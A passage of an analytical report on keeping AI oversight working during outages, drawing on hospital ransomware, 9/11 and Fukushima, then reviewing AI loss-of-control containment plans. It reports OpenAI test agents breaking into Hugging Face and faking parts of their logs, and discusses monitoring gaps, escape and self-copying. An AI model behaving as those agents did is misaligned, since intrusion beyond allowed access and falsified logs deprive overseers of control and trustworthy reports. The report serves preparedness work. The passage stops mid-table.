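The argument also applies only to shocks that cut power or networks. The ransomware attack in Pennsylvania and the staff losses at CISA weakened public bodies without shutting down any data centres. A recession might slow the construction of new data centres, but a developer short of money would have a strong reason to keep earning revenue from its existing models.

So the argument holds for a blackout that lasts several days and covers the places where the AI runs, which is somewhat reassuring about the most extreme disasters. It would be less reassuring to a government that cut the power to stop an AI system, because the government's phones might fail long before the data centre's diesel generators did.

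An AI emergency is still very unlikely to coincide with a blackout that happens by chance. ENTSO-E calls the Iberian blackout the most severe in Europe for over 20 years. If a given region had a 10-hour blackout once every 20 years, an AI emergency at a random moment would have about a 1 in 17,500 chance of happening during one. As with the ransomware attacks, this estimate does not cover a blackout that someone causes deliberately.

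Closing most of the gap should be cheap, because very few people need to stay in touch. Satellite phones and generators for on-call staff at the developer, the cloud provider and the responsible agency would cost far less than larger batteries at thousands of phone masts. The staff would need to test the phones together occasionally and keep a printed list of the numbers.

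## Hospitals working without computers after ransomware

Overseers who still have electricity and phones may have to work without their computers. Hospital staff have a lot of experience with this because ransomware gangs often attack hospitals. Unlike the judges who could pause Pennsylvania's civil cases, hospitals can't postpone urgent care such as stroke treatment. Hospitals also record deaths, so researchers can estimate how losing computers affects death rates.

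### Eight weeks of missed warnings in Ireland

The Health Service Executive (HSE) runs Ireland's public health services, which include 54 acute hospitals and employ about 130,000 people. On 14 May 2021, criminals encrypted roughly 80% of its computer systems. The HSE had rated the likelihood of a cyber attack at 75% and the impact as "Major" in its risk register, according to PwC's *Conti cyber attack on the HSE* (2021), an independent review commissioned by the HSE's board. But the organisation had only about 15 cybersecurity staff, two of them students, and no single person in charge of them.

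The attackers got in on 18 March, when an employee opened a malicious spreadsheet attached to an email. Several warnings followed:

- On 31 March, antivirus software on the employee's computer detected two common hacking tools. Its settings let it record them but not block them.
- On 10 May, a hospital asked its security supplier about alerts for one of these tools. The supplier said the risk was low because the antivirus software had dealt with the threat. In fact, the software had failed to quarantine the files.
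- On 12 May, another hospital asked the HSE about suspicious activity involving two internet addresses. Both belonged to HSE servers, but the HSE wrongly concluded that the hospital was the source.
- On 13 May, the HSE's antivirus supplier reported unhandled threats on at least 16 systems. The security team asked colleagues to restart the servers.

The ransomware started at 1 a.m. the next day. The hospital that had contacted the HSE escaped it, and the Department of Health blocked nearly all of it, because both had investigated their own alerts and called in outside specialists. As at Hugging Face in 2026, the security tools had detected the intruders, but too few people understood the alerts.

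The HSE took 57 days to detect the attack, compared with an average of 207 days, according to the Irish Comptroller and Auditor General's *Financial impact of cyber security attack* (2022). This is less impressive than it looks, because ransomware attackers reveal the attack themselves when they demand payment. The HSE took 130 days to restore service, compared with an average of 70.

### Care on paper

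The HSE switched off all its systems that morning to stop the ransomware spreading. Staff lost access to patient records, laboratory and imaging systems, email and networked phones. They used mobile phones, old analogue lines and fax machines, or went to find each other.

On the first morning, 31 of the 54 acute hospitals cancelled some services, including outpatient clinics, scans and planned operations. Radiotherapy stopped at all five HSE centres. Emergency care continued, the ambulance service was unaffected, and the COVID-19 vaccination system was offline for only a few hours.

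To order a blood test, someone filled in a form by hand and carried it to the laboratory, where staff entered the details manually. The result came back the same way, and each step added delay and another chance of error. One surgeon phoned a family doctor to ask where a patient was, although the patient had already had the operation. Another hospital couldn't look up its appointments, so it relied on patients bringing their letters.

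Parts of the health service that still used paper records probably coped best. PwC does not recommend going back to paper, since those parts also most needed modernising.

Nobody knows how much the attack harmed Irish patients. Many records were still on paper when PwC wrote its review, and COVID-19 was also disrupting care. But *Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks* (Straw, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) cites a report on five Irish cancer patients whose interrupted radiotherapy gave their tumours a chance to regrow.

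### What the continuity plans left out

| Date in 2021 | Servers decrypted | Applications restored |
|---|---|---|
| 14 June | 47% | 51% |
| 20 July | 94% | 86% |
| 17 August | 100% | 95% |
| 21 September | 100% | 99% |

Even this recovery depended on luck. On 20 May the attackers posted a link to a working decryption key, although the government had refused to pay. PwC thinks that without the key, recovery would very likely have taken much longer and some data would have been lost for good, because the HSE copied its backups to offline tape only periodically.

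The HSE had planned for bad weather, pandemics, serious accidents and terrorism, which all bring in more patients, but the plans assumed that the computers would keep working. Maternity hospitals had a plan for a short outage of their records system, but the HSE's plans did not cover losing all systems for weeks. The Stack reported that the HSE's only documented plan for recovering from widespread ransomware was for the system that manages user accounts.

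The HSE also had no list of which clinical systems to restore first, so the response teams could not initially concentrate on the most important ones. Five days in, it recognised that nobody was managing the whole effort and asked the army for help.

Clinicians also worried about legal liability, because they were treating patients without the usual scans and test results. A week after the attack, the state confirmed that its indemnity scheme covered these treatment decisions. An official who has to order an AI shutdown on partial evidence might hesitate for the same reason, and a government could settle the question of liability in advance.

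### Did more patients die?

The best evidence on deaths comes from the United States. *Hacked to Pieces?* (Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay, 2026) matched ransomware attacks from 2016 to 2021 with records from Medicare, the public insurance programme that mainly covers older people. The study concentrates on patients who were already in hospital when the attack began. Attacked hospitals send ambulances elsewhere, which changes their mix of patients, so comparing people who arrived before and after an attack would have been misleading.

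Patients in the hospital on the day of an attack tend to be sicker than other patients, since longer stays are more likely to include that day. The study corrects for this with difference-in-differences, the method used in the savings and loan study. It takes the gap in death rates between these patients and those whose stays had just ended, then subtracts the same gap at hospitals that were not under attack.

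Neprash and colleagues estimate that the in-hospital death rate during ransomware attacks rose by 1.27 percentage points relative to similar hospitals elsewhere in the same state, and by 1.40 points relative to hospitals attacked later. The average death rate was about 3.7%, so this is an increase of 34% to 38%, or 13 to 14 extra deaths per 1,000 patients in hospital during an attack. The uncertainty is large, as the lower estimate is compatible with a true effect of about 0.4 to 2.1 points.

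Hospitals hit by ransomware treated 17% to 24% fewer patients in the first week and recovered within three weeks, according to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Effects of Ransomware Attacks on Hospitals and Patients* (2026).

An earlier draft of the study, McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay's *Hacked to Pieces?*, covered 74 attacks on 163 hospitals and found a smaller increase of 0.77 points, narrowly missing statistical significance (p = 0.07). The published version uses more closely matched hospitals, which may explain part of the change, but the size of the change is a reason for some caution about the estimate. The draft also found no similar rise in deaths within 30 days of leaving hospital, perhaps because some of the patients who died in hospital would have died soon anyway, or because delays kept dying people there who would otherwise have gone home.

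Other results in the draft make it more likely that the attacks did cause deaths. The increase was larger, at 1.28 to 1.87 points, in the 31 attacks where news reports described diverted ambulances or delayed care. The hospitals had lost their information, but the number of clinicians at work did not change. Revenue from outpatient imaging fell by 44% in the first week. In Pennsylvania and Kansas, losing computers seemed much less serious than losing people, but that may be because most legal work can wait.

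Later research has not settled the size of the effect. Straw and colleagues reviewed 59 studies published up to July 2026 but could not combine them statistically because the outcomes were too different. They cite the Medicare estimate of 69 to 76 deaths in total, about one a month, and offer no estimate of their own. An older study of the 2017 WannaCry attack on Britain's National Health Service found no rise in deaths, but that attack ended within a day. Neprash now has $2.4 million to study the long-term effects on rural hospitals and those serving poorer patients (McDill, 2026, *New study to examine the effects of ransomware attacks*).

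### Crowding at the hospitals next door

On 1 May 2021, ransomware hit four San Diego hospitals that handled about a quarter of the region's inpatients, and the disruption lasted four weeks. *Ransomware Attack Associated With Disruptions at Adjacent Emergency Departments in the US* (Dameff, Tully and colleagues, 2023) measured the effects on two nearby emergency departments whose own computers still worked. Each column covers four weeks.

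| Two neighbouring emergency departments | Before | During | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients per day | 218 | 251 | 239 |
| Ambulance arrivals | 1,741 | 2,354 | 1,920 |
| Patients who left before seeing a clinician | 158 | 360 | 260 |
| Median wait for a treatment area | 21 min | 31 min | 23 min |
| Suspected stroke alerts | 59 | 103 | 65 |
| Median time from arrival to CT scan, stroke patients | 19 min | 18 min | 20 min |

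The number of patients stayed fairly high after the attack, so part of the increase may have been a general rise that spring. The number of ambulances fell much further, which suggests that the attack caused most of that increase. Stroke patients got their scans as quickly as before, presumably because the hospitals gave them priority, but more than twice as many people left without seeing a clinician.

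Cardiac arrest patients at the same two hospitals seem to have done much worse during the attack. Pham, Loo and colleagues (2024), in *Ransomware Cyberattack Associated With Cardiac Arrest Incidence and Outcomes*, looked at people whose hearts had stopped before they reached hospital. Four of ten survived with good brain function before the attack, one of 22 during it, and five of 12 afterwards. Longer ambulance journeys might explain this, but the study lacked complete journey times. With numbers this small, a few unusually severe cases could also account for much of the fall.

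The national data on nearby hospitals are more reassuring. In the draft by McGlave and colleagues, these hospitals absorbed almost all the emergency patients that attacked hospitals turned away, with no detectable rise in deaths. A study of eight attacks in California also found more emergency visits at nearby hospitals but did not examine patients' health, according to TechTarget's *Healthcare ransomware attacks lead to uptick in ED visits at nearby hospitals*. Unaffected hospitals nearby therefore seem able to cover for an attacked one in most cases, though perhaps not for patients who need treatment within minutes.

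### From wards to AI oversight

Nobody has measured how well people oversee AI during an outage, so the comparisons from here on are inference.

The lesson about staff losing practice at manual work probably applies well to AI safety measures. Some Irish hospitals had manual procedures ready, while staff elsewhere had to invent them. *Resilience against IT attacks in hospitals* describes a simulated ransomware attack at a German university hospital, apparently the first exercise of its kind at a large hospital in the country. Rehearsal probably helps, but none of this research measures the benefit by comparing staff who had practised with staff who hadn't. Some hospitals also lost their instructions for urgent conditions because they kept them on the internal network.

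An office that receives AI incident reports could easily make the same mistake with its contact list. It could still work on paper, though, because it probably gets few reports and an official can take one down over the phone. Working without the case system for a day each year would show staff what they would lack in an outage.

An official with a 15-day report can wait a few hours for a missing detail, but a developer's analyst often can't. In the Hugging Face intrusion, agents took roughly 11,700 recorded actions over one weekend, or about four a minute. In a Reddit post that Straw and colleagues collected, a clinician described a four-hour delay in a blood test for heart attacks. At their average rate, the agents would have taken almost 1,000 more actions during a delay that long.

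Fatigue is plausible too, although the evidence is testimony rather than error counts. Within about a week of the attack, managers at the HSE were worried enough about burnout to bring in occupational health staff and introduce rotas. Many employees were already exhausted from COVID-19. A small AI team could tire even sooner. Keeping one person at a desk around the clock takes 168 hours a week, which is more than four full-time jobs, so a team of five can barely staff a single post even when nobody is ill.

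The extra work continues after hospitals restore their computers. During the outage, Irish hospitals gave many patients temporary record numbers, and in December staff were still matching them to the originals. An Israeli hospital finished this kind of work after a similar attack, entering all the data it had collected by hand into its computers, according to *When all computers shut down*.

For people reviewing AI alerts, the time needed to catch up depends on how much spare capacity they have. If *a* alerts arrive each week and the team can review *c*, then after an outage of *D* weeks with no reviewing, clearing the backlog takes

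*D* × *a* / (*c* − *a*) weeks

A team that can handle 100 alerts a week and normally gets 90 needs nine weeks to clear the backlog from a one-week outage. If it could handle 150, it would need a week and a half. An agency that has cut its staff to match its normal workload would therefore recover slowly. The comparison with hospitals is weak where software reviews the alerts, since a monitor could probably work through a week of stored logs in hours, if the logs survived.

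The comparison with hospitals is weakest on help from neighbours. Two hospitals a mile apart do much the same work, so an ambulance can go to one when the other is down, but a sheriff who receives an urgent AI report is a poor substitute for California's Office of Emergency Services. The few bodies with suitable experts, such as CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute, could help more if they agreed beforehand to take each other's urgent reports. They would also need a way to prioritise reports about models that are still running over routine cases, as San Diego's hospitals seem to have done with strokes.

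### Can people review AI agents by hand?

A nurse whose monitor fails can still take a pulse and see that a patient has turned pale, but an analyst who loses the monitoring software has no similar way to check on an AI agent, because almost everything the analyst knows about it comes through a computer.

If an agent's logs are still available, people can read them, but there may be far too many to read. After the July 2026 incidents, Anthropic scanned roughly 481 million records of its models' activity. At 30 seconds per record, reading them all would take about four million hours, or a year's work for 2,000 people. Manual review is a realistic fallback for a handful of agents doing slow work, but not for thousands of agents.

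Reading a random sample would catch common faults but miss rare, dangerous ones. Suppose agents take a million actions a day and staff can read 1,000 of them. If 1% of actions contain an ordinary error, staff will see about ten. But if only 20 actions show that an agent is trying to escape, the chance of seeing at least one is 1 − 0.999²⁰, or about 2%. Staff could improve the odds by reading the riskiest kinds of action first, such as attempts to reach the internet, but they would need working software to pick those out.

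A second monitoring system, like the model Hugging Face ran on its own hardware, is a better fallback if staff have tested it and it shares no machines, login system or cloud provider with the original.

Attacked hospitals postponed planned operations and sent ambulances elsewhere, so the remaining staff had fewer patients. Developers could also reduce their workload by automatically pausing agents whenever monitoring stops, beginning with those that can reach outside networks. This should be easier than closing a ward, because most agents' work can wait. Some work can't wait, such as helping a hospital or defending a network, so developers would have to decide in advance which agents keep running and who watches them.

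The pause should be automatic, because people can misjudge how serious a situation is, as OpenAI's on-call staff did in June 2026. An automatic rule would sometimes stop harmless work, and developers would be tempted to loosen it after a few expensive false alarms. It also would not stop a copy of the model that had already escaped.

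## Emergency centres lost in New York in 2001 and Fukushima in 2011

On 11 September 2001, New York City lost its emergency management centre, and it had a replacement running within three days. On 11 March 2011, an earthquake cut power to the centre meant to manage a nuclear accident at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan, and officials abandoned the centre four days later as radiation rose. Unlike hospitals hit by ransomware, which had ordinary work to return to, these two centres existed to manage emergencies, and the emergencies themselves put them out of use.

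### From 7 World Trade Center to Pier 92

In an emergency operations centre, officials from the police, fire service, hospitals, transport and utilities sit together to share information and decide who does what. New York's was on the 23rd floor of 7 World Trade Center, across the street from the twin towers. It opened in 1999, cost about $13 million and had its own generators. It had no backup site, although terrorists had bombed the World Trade Center in 1993.

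According to the 9/11 Commission's 2004 report, staff left the centre at about 9:30 on the morning of the attacks, before representatives of any other agency had arrived. The building collapsed late that afternoon. The city lost the room, computers, maps and phones just as damage to the telephone network made it hard to call anyone in Lower Manhattan.

The staff worked from the Police Academy before moving to Pier 92, a passenger ship terminal on the Hudson River. A city technology official led the creation of the new centre there within 72 hours of the attack, according to the University at Albany. He had led the city's work on the year-2000 computer bug, which presumably taught him what systems each agency needed and who could supply them. Richard Rotanz, who helped re-establish and run the centre, had worked on the city's plans for handing out medicine after a biological attack.

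The choice of pier was partly luck. The emergency office had booked it for 12 September to practise that kind of medicine distribution, so it already had a very large hall available.

In *Creativity in Emergency Response to the World Trade Center Disaster*, the sociologists Kendra and Wachtendorf treat creativity as something organisations do during a response, and they call planning and preparedness its backbone. In a companion article on the rebuilding of the emergency centre, *Elements of Resilience After the World Trade Center Disaster* (2003), they argue that the attack destroyed the facility but left the organisation intact. Officials already knew each other and kept their previous roles. They could also draw on staff, equipment and space from the rest of the city, neighbouring states and the federal government, and these plentiful resources substituted for the backup centre that New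 York had never built.

SSRC's *Strength of a City*, a disaster-research essay on the attack, describes the management of the emergency as having "continued uninterrupted" through its most intense phase. But the 9/11 Commission found that the police and fire departments were not prepared to coordinate with each other, and that warnings from police helicopters did not reach the firefighters inside the North Tower. The loss of the centre probably explains little of this, because the two departments had worked separately for years and both towers fell within two hours.

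### One earthquake and tsunami, many safeguards

A nuclear reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down, so pumps must keep water flowing through it. At Fukushima Daiichi, the three operating reactors shut down automatically when the earthquake struck at 14:46, and from then on they depended on electricity from other sources. The table draws on *The official report of The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission* (2012), from an inquiry set up by Japan's parliament, the National Diet.

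| Safeguard | What happened to it |
|---|---|
| Several outside power lines, fed by two substations | The earthquake disabled both substations |
| A spare line from a neighbouring power company | Mismatched sockets kept it from supplying Unit 1 |
| Emergency diesel generators | They started, but 50 minutes later the tsunami flooded them or the equipment that distributed their power; one air-cooled generator kept supplying Unit 6 |
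| Batteries for instruments and valves | The flood disabled them at Units 1, 2 and 4; Unit 3's ran out on 13 March |
| 24 fixed posts for measuring radiation nearby | All but one washed away or lost their connection |

The generators and power equipment were in or near buildings about 10 metres above the sea, and the water reached about 14 metres. Outside power, generators and batteries were meant to be three separate protections, but all three were on the same coast, and the generators and most of the batteries were low enough for the same flood to reach them. The UN's IAEA concluded that the flood caused common-cause failures at each of the plant's first three levels of protection. The fourth level, limiting the damage from a severe accident, then lacked the power and instruments it needed.

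A made-up example shows why this is hard to fix by improving the safeguards one at a time. If three safeguards each fail independently in one emergency in 100, all three fail together in one emergency in a million. But if one emergency in 1,000 is a flood that disables all three, they fail together about once in 1,000 emergencies. Making each safeguard ten times as reliable against ordinary faults would barely change that rate, because nearly all of the risk comes from the flood. Moving one generator uphill, so that one safeguard could keep working through the flood, would reduce the risk more.

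According to the Diet commission, the regulator and the plant's owner, TEPCO, had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut all power. The regulator had also told power companies that they did not need to plan for a long power loss because one was unlikely, and then asked them to write the justification for that decision.

The two investigations differ on how much of the damage the earthquake caused. The Diet commission thought it might have caused a small leak at Unit 1 before the tsunami arrived. The IAEA found no sign that the shaking had affected the main safety features. Nobody could inspect the relevant pipes at the time. The question matters less here than it does to reactor designers, because the loss of power was enough to defeat the safeguards either way.

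### The off-site centre, five kilometres away

After a fatal accident at a nuclear fuel plant in 1999, Japan required an emergency centre within 20 kilometres of each nuclear power station. National officials, local governments and the plant's owner were to meet there, share information and coordinate the evacuation of residents. The centre for Fukushima Daiichi was in the town of Okuma, about five kilometres from the reactors. The Japanese government's investigation committee describes what happened to it in *Emergency Responses Required and Taken by Governments and Other Bodies*.

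The centre lost power first. The emergency generator started, but the earthquake had broken the pump that fed it from the main fuel tank, so it stopped once the small reserve tank was empty. Most of the staff moved to a radiation monitoring office next door. Power returned at about 1:00 the next morning, and they went back to the centre some time after 3:00. According to TEPCO's analysis, fuel damage in Unit 1 had begun at about 18:50 the previous evening.

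The centre's dedicated data lines stopped working within two hours of the earthquake, which cut off video conferences, email and the system for predicting where radiation would spread. Ordinary phone lines were congested and then failed at noon on 12 March, when the batteries ran out at the local telephone exchange. That left six satellite phones. One had a poor connection, and two were in vehicles parked outdoors, where rising radiation made them unusable.

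People also had trouble reaching the centre. The vice-minister who was to lead it set out from Tokyo by car at about 17:00, got stuck in traffic, switched to a military helicopter and arrived at about midnight. Five of the six nearby towns sent nobody, because they were dealing with the tsunami and moving their own residents. The health ministry's representative, who was to head the medical team, arrived ten days late. The staff had maps that covered only 10 kilometres around the plant, so they could not tell local officials where the boundary ran when the government extended the evacuation to 20 kilometres.

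From the morning of 12 March, the centre was inside the evacuation zone. Deliveries stopped, and from about 13 March the staff were running short of food, water and fuel.

The building also had no filters to keep radioactive dust out of its air. Another ministry had pointed this out in February 2009. An official at the nuclear regulator later gave the committee several reasons for not installing any, including that the concrete walls would provide enough shielding and that a radioactive cloud would pass quickly, so staff could switch off the ventilation. He was partly right about the walls, since the radiation on the morning of 15 March was at least ten times as strong outdoors as indoors. But the releases went on for days, which is too long to keep a crowded building sealed.

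The centre's designated replacement was in the city of Minamisoma, but local officials were already using that building to respond to the tsunami, and radiation was rising there too. On 15 March the staff moved instead to Fukushima city, about 60 kilometres from the plant. The committee found that communications improved after the move. The IAEA adds that the new site lacked the old one's equipment, including its direct links to local radiation monitors.

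Apart from its broken equipment, the centre lacked the authority to give orders to local governments. Its head had that power only if the prime minister delegated it to him, a step included in the government's annual nuclear drills. The regulator emailed a draft of the delegation on the first day, but nobody mentioned it at the first meeting of the national headquarters, and no delegation followed. The centre repeatedly asked Tokyo about it without getting a clear answer.

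TEPCO's own emergency building, on the site of the damaged plant, kept working. It had earthquake-isolating foundations, its own power supply and filtered air. TEPCO built it after a 2007 earthquake caused problems at another of its plants, and it opened only eight months before the tsunami. The building was much closer to the danger than the off-site centre, so distance does not explain which one kept working; the difference was that TEPCO had learned from an emergency of its own, while the regulator had only received a recommendation.

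Japan has since changed its arrangements. In a 2025 white paper, the Cabinet Office describes how the separate headquarters for a natural disaster and a nuclear accident should work together when both happen at once, which the plans in force in 2011 did not cover.

### FLEX, the American remedy

*The Logistics of Responding to a Nuclear Emergency* (Kobayashi, 2026) calls the Fukushima accident "a defeat of logistics". Plenty of equipment was on its way to the plant within hours, and the first of it arrived the next morning. But some of it had the wrong fittings, because the requests had not specified what the plant needed. Some truck drivers abandoned their deliveries for fear of radiation, so plant workers had to go and drive the trucks.

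After the attacks of September 2001, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had already required plants to prepare for large fires and explosions, partly with portable pumps. The Diet commission thought the Fukushima accident might have been preventable if Japan's regulator had passed those measures on to TEPCO and TEPCO had adopted them.

In 2012 the NRC went further and ordered plants to prepare for losing all normal and backup mains power at every reactor on a site, whatever the cause. Under the industry's method, known as FLEX, operators first rely on what the plant already has, such as batteries and pumps driven by the reactor's own steam. They then connect portable pumps and generators kept on the site. A site with two reactors keeps at least three sets of the most important equipment, in protected buildings or far enough apart that one event should not destroy them all. Finally,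 two national depots, in Memphis and Phoenix, supply larger equipment, which they aim to deliver within 24 hours. The depots use standard connectors, so the fittings should match.

FLEX is attractive mainly because it doesn't require anyone to guess which disaster will come. A portable generator, for example, is as useful after a flood as after a fire.

However, workers have to move FLEX's portable equipment into place and connect it in time, possibly in the dark and over debris. At Fukushima's Unit 1, fuel damage began little more than three hours after the tsunami, so FLEX would have helped only if the installed equipment had kept working until the portable equipment was connected. Portable machines can also fail to start after years in storage, and FLEX does not determine who is in charge. No American plant has yet had to rely on it to prevent a meltdown.

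The storage buildings also have to survive. When the NRC turned its order into a permanent rule in 2019, a majority of commissioners dropped a requirement to protect the equipment against newly calculated floods and earthquakes, preferring to deal with plants case by case. Many plants had already taken the new estimates into account. Still, the rule covers events more severe than plants plan for, so it seems odd that the equipment only has to survive the events they do plan for.

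A 2026 NRC proposal would use the expected frequency of an initiating event to decide whether a plant's design must cover it. This is a sensible way to spend a limited budget when the frequencies are reliable, but for rare floods they often aren't. TEPCO had used a low estimated probability of such a flood to put off protecting Fukushima Daiichi.

France created a national team, FARN, which brings trained people as well as equipment to a plant in trouble. This deals with a weakness of FLEX, which relies on the plant's own staff, who may be injured, exhausted or worried about their families.

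### Do organisations improvise well?

The response at Pier 92 fits what disaster sociologists had already described. Enrico Quarantelli and Russell Dynes, who helped found the Disaster Research Center in 1963, argued from decades of field studies that people rarely panic in disasters and that organisations adapt quickly. Existing agencies take on unfamiliar tasks, and new groups form to do work that nobody had assigned. Dynes criticised emergency plans that assume chaos and answer it with military-style command. He thought planners should build on a community's existing organisations and habits, and concentrate on helping those organisations cooperate.

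On 11 September 2001, ferries, tugs and private boats carried several hundred thousand people away from Lower Manhattan. There was no plan for an evacuation on that scale, but the crews already knew the harbour and each other.

Workers at Fukushima Daiichi improvised too, using car batteries to power instruments and fire engines to pump water into the reactors. The plant's superintendent, Masao Yoshida, made perhaps the most important decision when he kept pumping seawater into Unit 1 on the evening of 12 March. The prime minister's office had told him to wait while officials discussed it, but he believed that stopping would make the accident worse.

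The same episode is also evidence against improvisation, because the instruction to stop came from an improvised group. The official headquarters was getting information too slowly, so Prime Minister Naoto Kan had gathered a few politicians, advisers and officials on the fifth floor of his office. The group didn't know the pumping had already started. According to the Diet commission, its direct intervention, including Kan's visit to the plant, took up the time of the people responding to the accident and confused the chain of command.

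The evacuation had worse consequences. Officials improvised the evacuation zones, extending them from 3 to 10 to 20 kilometres within about a day. Many residents had to move several times, and some moved to places with higher radiation. Hospitals and nursing homes struggled to find transport, and 60 patients died that March from complications of the evacuation. With a good plan, officials could have arranged vehicles and beds in advance, though this would not have saved every patient, because moving very ill people is always dangerous.

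Investigators disagreed about another improvisation, the joint headquarters that Kan set up inside TEPCO's offices on 15 March. The Diet commission objected that the headquarters had no legal authority and called its creation "unfathomable". Some participants told the government's investigation committee that communication became smoother afterwards. Both could be right, because such an arrangement can speed up information while blurring responsibility.

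An older case shows that a good improvised solution can still fail. In 1949, a wildfire overtook a crew of firefighters at Mann Gulch in Montana. Their foreman lit a second fire, lay down in its ashes and survived. His men had never seen this done and ran past him, and thirteen firefighters died. The psychologist Karl Weick made the case famous in a 1993 article about how groups fall apart when they stop understanding what is happening.

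The sociologists' evidence is also limited because most of it consists of case studies, which can show that people adapted but seldom how many more they would have saved with a better plan. But Quarantelli and Dynes never claimed that improvisation makes planning unnecessary, and their work fits the details of these disasters fairly well. Improvisation went best when people already had the relevant skills and could see the results of what they did, and worst when people far from the plant made technical decisions with old information.

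Events at a second nuclear plant support this. The tsunami also knocked out most of the cooling at Fukushima Daini, 12 kilometres from the off-site centre, but the plant kept one outside power line and working control rooms. Its staff laid about nine kilometres of heavy cable by hand in little more than a day and brought all four reactors under control. Kobayashi counts Daini as a success for information sharing and logistics. The two plants had the same owner, so differences in training or company culture probably explain less of the difference in outcome than the surviving power line does.

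### What New York had and Fukushima lacked

The attack on New York devastated a small part of a huge, rich city, and there were still phones, offices, hotels and suppliers a few kilometres away. The city's lack of a backup site therefore mattered less than it might have. The disaster in Japan covered hundreds of kilometres of coast, blocked the roads and kept busy the towns that were supposed to help, so Fukushima's official backup site was useless.

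Time probably mattered even more. The towers fell on the first morning, and although the rescue was urgent, the original danger did not keep growing while officials fitted out the pier. At Fukushima, the reactors got steadily worse. Even if Japan had matched New York's 72 hours, counting from the tsunami, the replacement centre would have opened far too late, on the afternoon of 14 March, after the explosions at Units 1 and 3.

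New York's officials also knew who was in charge, while staff at Fukushima's off-site centre spent days unsure whether they could give orders. This difference is easy to exaggerate, since New York's police and fire commanders didn't work well together either. With only two cases and so many differences between them, nobody can say how much each difference contributed.

### Which of these does AI emergency response have?

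No AI emergency has yet disabled the people responding to it, so everything under this heading is inference.

People responding to an escaped AI model would have a large advantage over the responders in New York and Fukushima, because they could easily find a room to replace a lost emergency centre. The model would probably not block roads or injure officials, and most of the experts could work from anywhere with an internet connection.

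Shutting down an AI system should also be simpler than shutting down a reactor, because a computer stops computing when it loses power, while a reactor needs cooling long after it stops. This advantage disappears if the model has copied itself to machines that nobody has identified. The incident would then continue while responders got organised, as it did at Fukushima. An AI system working at the pace of the agents that broke into Hugging Face could take more than 17,000 actions in 72 hours.

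Emergency responders may be more exposed to the danger than they realise. Japan put its emergency centre near the reactors so that inspectors could reach it quickly, which was reasonable for an ordinary accident. An AI emergency team makes a similar choice if it uses the same cloud provider, login system or AI assistant as the developer it is dealing with. A model that got into the shared system could read the team's messages or lock the team out. A few computers and accounts with no connection to any of those services would give the team the kind of protection that an air filter would have given the Japanese centre.

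New York could call on hundreds of suppliers, while an AI response would depend on a handful of cloud providers and developers, one of which might be the source of the problem. Hugging Face could fall back on a model running on its own hardware, but a state emergency office would have to arrange one beforehand.

Working relationships are probably what AI emergency response lacks most. Much of the response in New York depended on them, and people build them over years of meetings and exercises. CISA has lost most of its partnership staff, and few engineers at AI companies would know whom to contact in government.

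CISA and the two California offices that SB 53 relies on have less authority than Japan's prime minister had in 2011. He had a power that he could have delegated, whereas none of them can order a developer to shut down a model. Fukushima's officials had rehearsed the delegation every year and still forgot it during the accident, which is a good reason for any future shutdown law to pass the power to a deputy automatically.

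A version of FLEX for AI would be cheap because it would need only clean laptops, a tested model for reading logs, and drives big enough to store them. File compatibility would need the most attention. Developers record what their models do in different formats, and outside experts might lose the first day trying to open the files. Each developer could give the government's AI testers a sample of its logs once a year, so the testers could check that their own tools can read them.

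## Plans for containing an AI system that is out of control

Between July 2025 and May 2026, researchers published four plans for dealing with an AI system that operates outside anyone's control. None of the plans comes from a government, and no real incident has yet required such a plan, since OpenAI could still turn off the models that broke into Hugging Face. Fukushima's emergency centre also had a plan, but the accident cut off the power, phones and deliveries that the plan relied on. The AI plans therefore need to be checked for who would act, how they would communicate, which law they would act under and what staff they would have.

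*AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), published slightly before these plans, examined how well the US government could detect and respond to AI threats, including loss of control. It drew on counter-terrorism, cybersecurity and pandemic planning.

### Who is supposed to act

*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a report from the research organisation RAND, divides the work into detection, escalation and containment. It recommends that AI developers prepare fast, flexible containment measures, write escalation procedures and rehearse them. Governments would help to define loss of control, track computing resources, consider compulsory incident reporting and protect whistleblowers. Its most important finding is probably that no clear threshold exists at which an incident should trigger an emergency response.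 It also warns that containment may fail if the system gains control of significant resources before anybody notices.

Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), by Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, is mostly about prevention. It advises whoever deploys an AI system to give it only the access and permissions it needs, especially in the military, critical infrastructure and AI research. It includes "easy-to-enact emergency response plans" in a list of further measures, but refers readers to RAND and others for what the plans should contain. Restricting access in advance also makes an emergency response less necessary, since officials don't have to disconnect a system from the power grid if it never had access.

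The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, concentrates on warning signs. Its report *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) lists seven behaviours to watch for, including deception, resisting shutdown and acquiring resources without permission. The report's scale runs from Level 0, when nobody has seen any of these behaviours, to Level 5, when control has failed and the harm is widespread. Above a certain point on the scale, only destructive measures can make the system safe again.

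The July 2026 intrusion suggests that the scale would be hard to apply. Level 1 covers behaviour seen only in research or controlled tests, and OpenAI's agents were undergoing a test. But Level 4 includes systems that operate outside their intended limits and actively undermine safety mechanisms, and these agents broke into another company and faked parts of their logs. Two careful officials could therefore rate the same incident three levels apart. No law requires anyone to act on a rating, even if officials agree on it.

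Tkeshelashvili and colleagues also argue that the risk is higher where enforcement, auditing and institutions are weak, because deceptive AI behaviour can go unnoticed for longer. They mean poor and conflict-affected countries, but the same reasoning should apply to a rich country whose agencies have lost their experts.

### Three classes of containment

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) gives the most detailed of the four plans for stopping a system. It distinguishes accidental from adversarial loss of control. In an accident, no AI system is trying to escape. For example, many AI agents might react to each other too quickly for people to step in, as trading programs do in a stock market flash crash. In an adversarial case, an AI system deliberately works against the people trying to control it.

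Gruetzemacher recommends handling accidents with circuit-breakers, which trip automatically at a preset limit and reset quickly. Stock exchanges already halt trading this way when prices plunge, and nuclear reactors shut down this way too. Against an adversary, he recommends that officials authorise each step of an escalation, with harsher steps needing more senior approval, and keep each step in force until they have verified that the threat is gone.

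His three classes of containment depend on how much infrastructure has to stop.

| Class | What it restricts | Circuit-breakers for accidents | Escalation against an adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
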